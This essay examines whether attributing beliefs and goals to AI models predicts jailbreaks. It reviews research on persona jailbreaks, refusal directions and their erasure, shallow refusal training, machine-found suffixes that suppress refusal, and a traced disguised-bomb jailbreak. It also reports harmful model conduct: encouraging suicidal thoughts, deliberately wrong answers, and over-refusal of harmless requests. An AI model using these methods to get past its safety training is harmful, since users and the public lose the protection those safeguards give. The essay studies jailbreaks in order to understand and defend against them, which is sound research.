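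The researchers also tested 1,100 prompts that each paired a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the Assistant, the models gave far fewer harmful answers. They usually still discussed the question but gave a harmless answer.

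To test whether a persona predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second question at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Our usual prediction is therefore less reliable when the model is far from the Assistant, and we can use what we know about the character to make a better one.

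The account also predicts failures when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts. Someone who knows about drift would trust the assistant less as an emotional conversation went on, whereas someone who attributes to it a fixed wish to avoid harm would expect it to be especially careful with a distressed user.

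How drift builds up is less clear, which matters for explaining gradual commitment. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. This suggests that the model responds mostly to what the user has just written. But users write in response to the conversation so far, so their latest message already reflects some of it.

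Beckmann and Butlin found that the model's own earlier answers also affect which character it plays. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to present itself as conscious. Without changing any of the text, they edited the stored activations from its earlier answers to make them more Assistant-like. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. This was one conversation with one model, but it suggests that gradual commitment works partly because the model draws on a record of the character it has been playing.

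Lu and colleagues also limited how far the activations of Qwen and Llama could move away from the Assistant. This reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. The result partly shows the link to physical structure that Engel found missing in Dennett, because changing one direction in the activations alters behaviour much as a change of character would. Either the limit was too loose to prevent the remaining harmful answers, or these jailbreaks also work in other ways.

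### Changed belief, role play or deceit

When an assistant complies with a request set in a story, it may believe the story, play along with it, or recognise it as an excuse. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why these are hard to tell apart. In one scenario from a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. The reply reads much more like a scene from a novel than the lie it looks like, because people don't narrate their own posture when they lie.

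The researchers asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. When asked to guess who would write such a prompt, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it return to its own identity.

When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to give up this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a much weaker effect, so they concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. That seems reasonable, since a model has few other ways of finding out which company made it. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen, although a test that compared its answer with the facts would have recorded a lie.

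In another case, the researchers gave the model Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question from a user who claimed to be building a weapon and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then immediately explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It probably had two conflicting goals, to refuse and to follow the instruction about format. The wrong answer looked like deceit, but a model trying to fool the user would not have explained it.

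We often work out what people believe by comparing what they say with what they do. With an assistant that only converses, we have only its statements, and when two of them conflict it is hard to know which to count as its belief. Assistants that also run programs and send messages should be easier to interpret.

Playing a character also differs from becoming one. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant asked to play Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed deeply into the character does not. They also cite evidence that convincing historical roles leave a model's internal representation of what is true largely intact, while training that makes a model broadly malicious changes it more. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies the same distinction. The mention of a villain in a prompt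 therefore gives a predictor only weak evidence that the assistant has lost its usual goals.

### Which entity has the goals

So far "the assistant" has variously meant a model, a conversation and a character. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that anyone who infers a mental state from a chatbot's words must specify what is supposed to have that state. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers separates this from the question of whether the state is real. On his view, quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. This leaves open whether the system really believes or wants anything. Chalmers grants quasi-beliefs even to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map.

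There are several candidates for what has the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty for a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A design and a set of weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Hardware instance | A machine running the model | It handles many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between machines |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | A jailbreak can change its character midway |
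| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the provider switches models | Its character can change, and so can the model |
| Persona | A stable character with its own values and traits | Several can appear in one conversation |

Chalmers favours the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* argues that a thread can be real by comparing it to an online shopping cart, which persists although no single machine holds it. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model receives only the text of the conversation. A model writing a rhyming couplet may represent the last word of the second line before starting that line, so a new model that takes over halfway might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance and two kinds of persona, one limited to a single conversation and one that reappears across many.

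The case for the virtual instance is based on memory. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his head, but most people would say he was still Gage. Similarly, a persona that emerges halfway through a conversation has access to everything that came before. Personas, however, allow better predictions. Goldstein and Lederman proposed that each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has any other goals its prompt specifies. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this would not predict that some models gradually come to claim consciousness without anyone telling them to.

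The persona seems to be the best choice for predicting jailbreaks, because we can use its goals to predict behavior for as long as it lasts, though not to predict when another persona will replace it. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces a simple mechanism for choosing personas, which they call a router. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, the router might select whichever persona each user finds most engaging. No persona would have the goal of keeping users talking, so someone who understood every persona perfectly could still make wrong predictions.

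They also describe two more extreme views. One is that the model is like an operating system that runs the characters and wants nothing itself. The other is that it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth, and their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked. 88% of the time, it wrote the result that led to the task it liked, and 1% of the time it wrote the other result. In similar tests, the model before its assistant training typically gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The model may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to its other characters.

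*Fictionalism about Personas* treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates, and so avoids attributing real mental states to any of these candidates.

### When a repair predicts nothing

Congdon (2025) argues in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-beliefs are of limited use if a single prompt can reverse them. A model told to act as a villain will seem to believe and want the opposite of what it did before. This is a good objection to attributing one fixed set of beliefs to the model throughout a conversation. It is a weaker objection to attributing beliefs to personas, because we know a lot about how villains talk and can predict many of the answers from the prompt.

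The 1,100 persona jailbreaks show roughly how much such a repair improves prediction. The revised prediction, that the model would answer as the character would, was right for 65.3% to 88.5% of them, depending on the model. The original prediction, that the model would not give a harmful answer, was right for the rest. By the measure we applied to Dennett's dots, this single revision, applied to all the prompts, shortens the record of which answers were harmful by about 7% for the most resistant model and by nearly half for the least resistant. These figures probably overstate the benefit, since the designers of the prompts chose characters likely to comply.

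A revised account of the assistant's goals is ad hoc if we choose the persona after reading the answer. Suppose an assistant refuses a request in ten stories and complies in the eleventh, and we explain that the eleventh story led it to adopt the persona of a reckless novelist. If so, the assistant should also adopt that persona in similar stories and take risks with other requests. If changing one unimportant word brings back the refusal, the explanation is wrong. Inventing a new persona for every surprising prompt would only give us a list of known responses, without predicting new ones.

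Marks and colleagues don't use personas to explain every jailbreak. Attackers also use automated search to find strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that such a string exploits a bug in the model and spoils its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk could change how a character behaves. They doubt that the model is portraying the Assistant as a character who is more willing to help people who type such strings.

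## Jailbreaks that only the model's internal workings explain

Some jailbreaks, such as machine-found strings of apparent nonsense and requests with odd formatting, contain nothing that looks like a reason to comply. An assistant may also answer a request it has already refused many times in nearly the same words.

We can't easily repair these failed predictions the way we repaired those about stories and flattery. A meaningless string is no evidence that a request is harmless, and it doesn't appeal to any goal we could plausibly attribute to the model. Repeated tries are even harder to explain, because the same beliefs and goals would have to account for ninety-nine refusals and one answer. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations inside the models, mostly open-weight ones, which anyone can download and study.

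### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions.

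They did this at several layers and positions and kept the difference that had the most effect on refusal. This is the refusal direction. To erase it, they removed from every activation *x* the part that points along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*,

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to a length of 1. If the refusal direction were north, a walk of 3 km east and 4 km north would become a walk of 3 km east.

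The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction hardly affected most other abilities. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%. However, the models did worse on a test about common misconceptions.

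Arditi and colleagues also examined how a meaningless string works as a jailbreak. They gave the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, 128 harmful instructions in three forms: alone, followed by one machine-found string, and followed by random strings of the same length. The model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction was alone or followed by a random string. With the machine-found string, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. Part of the cause was in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but when the machine-found string was added, they drew on the string instead.

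Both kinds of string are gibberish, so a goal-level prediction has to treat them alike. Only the activations show why one works and the other doesn't. This part of the evidence comes from one string and one small model, and the researchers warn that the direction they found might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal.

Later work found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Adding any of them made models refuse more often, but the style of refusal varied. Directions from incomplete requests produced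 short expressions of confusion, while some others produced moral objections. When the directions were added at the strengths the researchers report in most detail, the models refused almost everything, including harmless requests, so similar refusal rates at those strengths are weak evidence that the directions do the same thing.

Erasing the directions separates them better. The table gives the share of a model's refusals that disappeared.

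| Model | Erasing a direction from one kind of refusal | Erasing a direction from a mixture of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a core, which one direction can capture if researchers calculate it from varied examples, though each kind also has components of its own. The shared core helps explain how one string can work with many unrelated requests.

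### Refusals that depend on their first words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after their training as assistants. Given 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama began its reply with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and the trained Gemma began with a single stock phrase 96.7% of the time.

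The researchers then took the versions of Llama and Gemma without assistant training and started their replies with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Even a model that has never learned to refuse will usually finish a refusal that has already begun, because such texts normally continue that way.

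Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening),

and training can make the product very small by reducing only the first factor. This seems to be what happened. The trained and untrained versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less in those they gave to later tokens. When Qi and colleagues started the trained Llama's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the result was harmful 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the figure was 57.0%.

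To test this, they trained the same model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. On the same set of instructions, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for machine-found strings and from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated sampling with varied settings. Shallow training was therefore a large part of the weakness, but machine-found strings still succeeded fairly often after the extra training.

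Shallow training also explains why a nearly identical try can succeed. Assistants usually choose each token partly at random, so now and then a reply begins without the stock phrase. Suppose that this happens once in a hundred replies and that half of those replies become harmful. The prediction that the model won't give a harmful answer is then wrong only once in 200 tries, and most users would accept that as noise. But if the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is

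1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is 39% for 100 tries and 92% for 500. If deeper training reduced the half to 5%, the chances would be about 5% and 22%. The request is the same each time, so no revision of the assistant's beliefs or goals could tell us which try will succeed.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines why the opening of a reply has so much influence. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Starting its reply with a phrase of agreement reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then strengthened the signal for harm in the model's activations at different points of the reply. Strengthening it over the first half raised refusals to 42%, about the same as strengthening it over the whole reply. Strengthening it over the second half raised them to only 6%, even at double strength. Some of the recovery is probably due to general disruption,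 because random directions restored about 14% in a similar test.

Kwon also tested a version of the model without safety training. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the phrase of agreement, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The phrase seems to work through ordinary text continuation, which operates whether or not a model has learned to refuse anything. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also analyse a jailbreak as a contest between continuing the text and refusing. This kind of explanation again belongs to the design stance.

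Developers can change how far into a reply a model's refusal behavior extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training with a staged method in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

### Registering harm and complying anyway

The refusal direction comes from a comparison of harmful and harmless requests, so erasing it might make the model represent harmful requests as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the formatting markers between the request and the assistant's reply.

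When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations after the markers resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the end of the request thus mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those after the markers mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

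The markers also affect behaviour. When the researchers left them out, refusal rates for the same harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen 2. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, also refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter.

To test whether the two signals have different causal effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harm signal changed the models' answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". If the refusal signal had made the request seem harmful, it should also have changed the answer.

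Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to extend this test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Strengthening the harm signal reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. It at first seemed to reverse 23% in Llama-3.1 8B, but the effect vanished in a stricter test that used a random direction for comparison. The evidence that the harm signal controls a model's judgement is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

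Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the model's activations still marked successful jailbreak prompts as harmful.

| Model | Meaningless strings | Standard texts wrapped around a request | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The repair that changes a belief has some support for persuasion, where the model no longer registered the request as harmful in 25% to 58% of the successful cases. It fails for nearly all the meaningless strings, because the model registered the harm and complied anyway. This fits the earlier finding that such a string suppresses the refusal direction.

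Different jailbreaks may share a final step. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) calculated a direction in the model's activations from one class of jailbreak and used it to make other classes less effective. A persuasive argument and a meaningless string could both ultimately weaken the refusal signal, even if only the argument changes how the model assesses harm.

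Other studies find a similar separation in longer exchanges. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the signals for harm and for attack success are only weakly similar in multi-turn conversations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's assessment of harm remains readable deep into a harmful reply. The assessment is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn.

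Models differ in how much refusal depends on their wider moral judgement. In OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal relied on a narrow signal for harm and used little of the moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. Erasing the refusal direction barely changed the accuracy of its moral judgements. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusal relied on moral content more broadly, and erasing the refusal direction reduced accuracy from 75% to 60.4%.

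Refusal rates alone don't show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it but didn't refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about requests in unusual encodings, a standard example of mismatched generalisation. Its researchers tried to answer the question by analysing activations but withdrew that analysis, so the question remains open for those requests.

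### A jailbreak followed word by word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in detail. The prompt disguised the word "bomb" and asked the model to piece it together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave one sentence of explanation and then refused to continue. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused at once.

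They built a replacement model, an approximate copy of the network made of features that people can more easily interpret. With it they traced which features led to each word of the reply, and then tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. The reply went through four stages:

1. Before writing anything, the model worked out the letters of the disguised word separately. No feature for the whole word became active, so the model had nothing to recognise as dangerous.
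2. After it wrote "bomb", two features related to harmful requests became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength for the direct question. The model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs at this point, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for bombs raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.
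3. Once the model had started to explain how to make a bomb, the features for making bombs reached about 80% of their strength for the direct question. Even so, the probability that it would break off and refuse was only about 5%.
4. When the sentence ended, features for the start of a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests, and the model refused.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that pressure to finish a grammatical sentence delayed the refusal. If so, a reply without sentence breaks should delay it further, and the jailbreak was somewhat more effective when the reply had no punctuation. Switching off the features for new sentences gave less clear results. The model refused directly if the researchers held its attention patterns fixed, but continued to comply if they let those patterns change. Part of the mechanism therefore runs through attention, which the method does not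 trace. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so this case may not be typical.

Grammar can also prolong a refusal. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) studied a version of the prompt with a different disguise, which the model refused. When they changed the request to a harmless one, how to *detect* a bomb, the model still refused, replying that it did not give advice about creating explosives. It answered the same question when "bomb" was spelled normally. Having begun with a refusal, the model apparently completed the sentence with something it would normally refuse. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence correctly mentioned bomb detection instead.

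A revised belief explains the beginning of the traced jailbreak quite well. The model didn't realise what it was being asked because the prompt disguised the word. We would then expect it to refuse as soon as the request became plain, but it carried on to the end of the sentence. We could explain this by adding a desire to finish sentences that temporarily outweighs the desire to avoid harm. This added desire has some predictive value, since it fits both the delayed refusal and the mistaken one. But an agent that cared about preventing harm would be unlikely to put grammar first, and we would have little reason to suggest such a desire without knowing how the model produces text. It is simpler to treat the tendency to finish sentences as part of the model's design.

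### Weakness of will

A model that internally represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway seems to show something like weakness of will. A person shows weakness of will when, for example, they pour another drink while still believing that it would be a mistake.

The label has some use as a description because it distinguishes these jailbreaks from those in which the model misses the harm or plays a persona that doesn't care. It also suggests that the assessment of harm should survive a change in behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to accept harmful instructions, but the harm signal hardly changed.

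Calling the model weak-willed doesn't help us predict which string will work. We can often predict a person's lapse because we know what tempts them, so we expect someone trying not to drink to give in sooner at a party than in a library. A meaningless string contains nothing that could tempt the model. Whether we add a machine-found string or a random one to a harmful request, the model has the same judgement to act against and no more temptation to do so, so we can call it weak-willed only after we have seen which string succeeded.

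Like these jailbreaks, weakness of will undermines the step from beliefs and goals to action in a goal-level prediction. Stich's soft line would allow for such a defect if we could specify it. But for these jailbreaks, we would have to specify it as a list of strings or as an effect on the activations, and in either case we would no longer be using the intentional stance.

The model may also lack the right kind of judgement. A signal can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without being a decision that it would be best to refuse. In OLMo-3, refusal makes little use of the model's wider moral judgement even when nothing interferes, so the model is unlike a person whose conscience loses a struggle. Kwon's results fit that comparison better. With a weaker phrase of agreement, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a stronger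 harm signal. The signal seems to have had some influence, which the stronger phrase overwhelmed.

An intentional description may work better for models that reason before they answer. Reblitz-Richardson inserted short pieces of analysis into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. The model refused in all seven cases where the analysis presented a harmless request as harmful, and it complied in six of the ten cases where the analysis excused a harmful request. These samples are very small, but the model's behavior changed in the direction that the inserted reasons supported, which we could have predicted without knowing anything about its activations.

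### The likeness to adversarial bugs

Jailbreak strings found by automated search resemble adversarial bugs in images. In both cases, random changes usually do nothing, and attributing a plausible belief or goal to the model doesn't help predict which change will work. The strings therefore also fit Dennett's description of a short-circuit falsification.

Unlike a fooled classifier, a jailbroken assistant can still answer competently, and it usually still detects that the request is harmful. The intentional stance therefore still helps us predict the content of the answer, even when we need the activations to explain why the assistant answered at all.

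Strings can also be less fragile than the bugs that Crawford and colleagues studied. The string that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed the refusal direction across many requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same direction to study when a string made for one request works on other requests or other models. In this respect, such strings are more like the non-robust features that several networks learn from the same photographs. But a meaningless string is no evidence that a request is harmless, while a non-robust feature is evidence for the label that the network gives.

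## What is gained by dropping to the design or physical stance

When a meaningless string makes an assistant answer a harmful request, the assistant's beliefs and goals tell us nothing about why that string worked, but its activations do. This suggests an argument for giving up the intentional stance in such cases:

1. The failures are systematic, because an attacker can produce them on demand.
2. No attribution of beliefs and goals predicts them, unless we invent it after each failure.
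3. An account of the system's design or mechanism does predict them.
4. So in these cases we must predict from design or mechanism.

The conclusion follows only if we add another premise, that wrong predictions harm the predictor enough to justify the effort of using a lower-level account. Without it, Dennett's gambler Jones could accept the three existing premises and keep betting on his simple pattern, because they don't imply that he has to get these cases right. The added premise is probably true for a developer whose assistant is under attack and false for someone sorting holiday photographs. So the reply that we can tolerate the failures as noise limits who has to accept the conclusion, but it doesn't refute the argument.

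The claim that the failures are systematic is safe for undefended classifiers, which attackers can fool on practically every photograph, and for jailbreak strings that work on many requests. It is weaker for repeated attempts at the same request, where only the success rate is regular.

The claim that no attribution predicts the failures is false for many jailbreaks. Asking what the character would do gave the right prediction for most of the persona jailbreaks, so the argument doesn't cover those. Non-robust features are a harder case because the repaired attribution, though not ad hoc, is of little use to a person who has only the photograph. The premise should therefore be that no attribution *the predictor could use* predicts the failure. In that form it covers non-robust features as well as adversarial bugs and machine-found strings.

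That leaves the claim that a lower-level account does better, which is harder to assess because "design or mechanism" covers several different things.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett compared the stances using the Game of Life, a toy world invented by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. For example, a row of three cells that are on becomes a column of three. The middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on, the end cells have only one each and go off, and the cells above and below the middle have three and come on. This rule determines everything that happens in the world, so anyone who applies it to every cell can predict the world's future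 perfectly.

Some patterns behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an eater can consume a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Someone who knows this can predict how large arrangements will behave without calculating every cell, but only if nothing gets in the way, since stray debris can break either object.

With enough gliders and eaters, one could build a general-purpose computer and have it play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer. To predict the next move from the physical stance, we would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, applying the rule roughly 10^18 times. From the intentional stance, we only have to find a good move for White.

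Dennett mentioned that the chess prediction could fail if the program played badly, or if debris drifted in and broke the machine before the game ended. Someone who studied the program could foresee the bad play but not the debris, because neither the program nor the position on the board includes a stray glider heading for the machinery. Only someone watching the cells could predict the collision.

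In a footnote, Dennett ranked the stances by their power. When predictions conflict, those from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance. The more powerful stances have less "portability" and usually require more computation than the predictor can manage.

A single physical prediction is practical for a neural network. A language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one per second would take about 500 years, but a suitable chip takes a fraction of a second. If the assistant chooses tokens partly at random, the predictor also needs the random numbers. Reading the activations is also easy. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau told Yascha Mounk that researchers can look at billions of a network's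 signals within minutes, and that the challenge is making sense of them.

The number of inputs is the main obstacle, because each computation covers only the input it started from, and nobody could run one for every slightly altered version of even a single photograph. The results also don't transfer well between models. We can use the same reasoning to predict refusals from different companies' assistants, but researchers had to calculate a separate refusal direction for each of the 13 models they studied.

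An adversarial example is like the debris in that a prediction about cats and dogs leaves out what matters. But the network's units do the same kind of arithmetic on the altered photograph as on the original, so nothing in the network breaks. The debris also leaves the rule of the Game of Life intact. We can say it breaks the chess player only because we know what the gliders and eaters were for. To call a network broken or badly designed, we would need a similar account of what its parts are for, though nobody designed them one by one.

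### What counts as the design of a trained network

Neural networks "are grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. This is awkward for the design stance, which predicts from the functions of parts. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argued that Dennett had run together two different stances:

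- From the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that a rational designer gave the thing its purpose and gave the parts their functions.
- From the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns the purpose and functions without assuming anything about a designer. Engineers investigating a gas explosion may say that a light switch functioned as the detonator, though nobody designed it to be one.

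Asking what an artifact would be good for can lead to a different conclusion than asking what its makers believed. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as batteries, so someone who asks only what they would be good for may conclude that they generated electricity. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls and that their makers believed the metals protected against divine terror. To argue for that, archaeologists have to consider the makers' beliefs.

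We can take the intentional designer stance towards a neural network's developers, who chose its general layout, training data and training objective. These choices are good evidence of what the developers wanted but weaker evidence of what they got. *Making the "stance" explicit* argues that training an agent with rewards favours behaviour that earns reward, but that it doesn't follow that the agent has reward as its goal, or any goal at all. Similarly, developers used refusal training because they wanted assistants that would not help with crimes, but the models could largely satisfy the training by learning to begin with a refusal.

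We need the teleological design stance for the parts inside the network. Researchers found a refusal direction in these models that nobody had put there. They say its function is to produce refusals because this description predicts what happens when they add or erase it. The raw computation through the weights lies below both design stances and involves no functions of this kind.

Explanations of adversarial examples and jailbreaks draw on all three of these sources:

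| Explanation | What it draws on | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label | Training objective | Attacks will often carry over between networks |
| Safety training covers too few kinds of request | Training objective and data | Unfamiliar formats will get past refusal |
| Refusal depends on the first few words | Training objective and output probabilities | A reply that starts harmfully will often continue that way |
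| Features overlap in superposition | Functions found inside | The form of a successful attack, in small networks |
| A string suppresses the refusal direction | Functions found inside | The same string may work on many requests |
| Small changes add up across the weights | Raw computation | Which change will fool this network on this photograph |
| An adversarial bug exploits a quirk | Raw computation | Which change will fool this network but few others |

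The training objective lets us predict what sort of input will cause trouble, but to find a particular altered photograph, an attacker normally computes through the weights of the target or a similar network. The attacker is then using the physical stance, and can predict the wrong label before giving the picture to the classifier. Knowing what functions the parts of a network perform can explain why one jailbreak string works on many requests, but someone still has to search for the string.

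The split also changes what a predictor can do after a failure. Vermaas and colleagues point out that someone whose functional prediction fails can turn to the designer's intentions, whereas Dennett's picture suggests a single route downward, from goals to functions to physics. With assistants, turning to the designer's intentions often takes the least work. A user who knows that safety training consisted mostly of plainly worded requests can guess, without examining any activations, that a request in an odd format might get through.

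Knowing the design also gives us a reason to trust goal-level predictions where they work. Vermaas and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that if an organism had acquired rational dispositions entirely by accident, we would be foolish to expect them to continue. We can expect an assistant's refusals to continue because it was trained to refuse, but this reason is strongest for requests similar to those in its training.

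### Whether refusal needs a goal to explain it

Jonathan Bennett asked why we don't always prefer a chemical explanation of an animal's behaviour to one in terms of wants and thoughts, since chemistry is deeper and more precise. His answer, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is that wants and thoughts can group behaviour that chemistry would not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, but in every case it is doing something likely to get it food. This allows predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett thought that we should speak of wants and thoughts only where they group behaviour in this way, which he called the unity condition.

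He contrasted this with an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of input triggers one kind of movement, so there is no variety of inputs and movements for a desire to unify.

Refusal in older chat models falls somewhere between these two animals. The inputs are varied, since requests for a poison recipe, a threatening letter and a forged prescription may share hardly any words. The simplest description that covers all three is that they could do harm. The outputs were more like the tentacles, since Llama 2 nearly always began its refusals with one of two stock phrases. A single direction inside the model also controlled much of this behaviour.

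Researchers still need the goal of avoiding harm to explain the refusal direction. They found the direction by sorting instructions into harmful and harmless ones, and they need the same distinction to say what normally activates it. But the direction doesn't group requests quite as the goal does. Refusals of incomplete requests, and of requests beyond the model's abilities, also partly depend on it, and avoiding harm would not explain those refusals.

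Bennett's condition allows mistakes. An animal can still be seeking food when it snaps at something inedible, provided the situation resembles ones in which it could get food. We can explain some refusals of harmless requests the same way, because those requests resemble harmful ones. We can't explain compliance this way when a meaningless string produces it, because adding the string to a harmful request doesn't make the request resemble a harmless one in any way relevant to harm.

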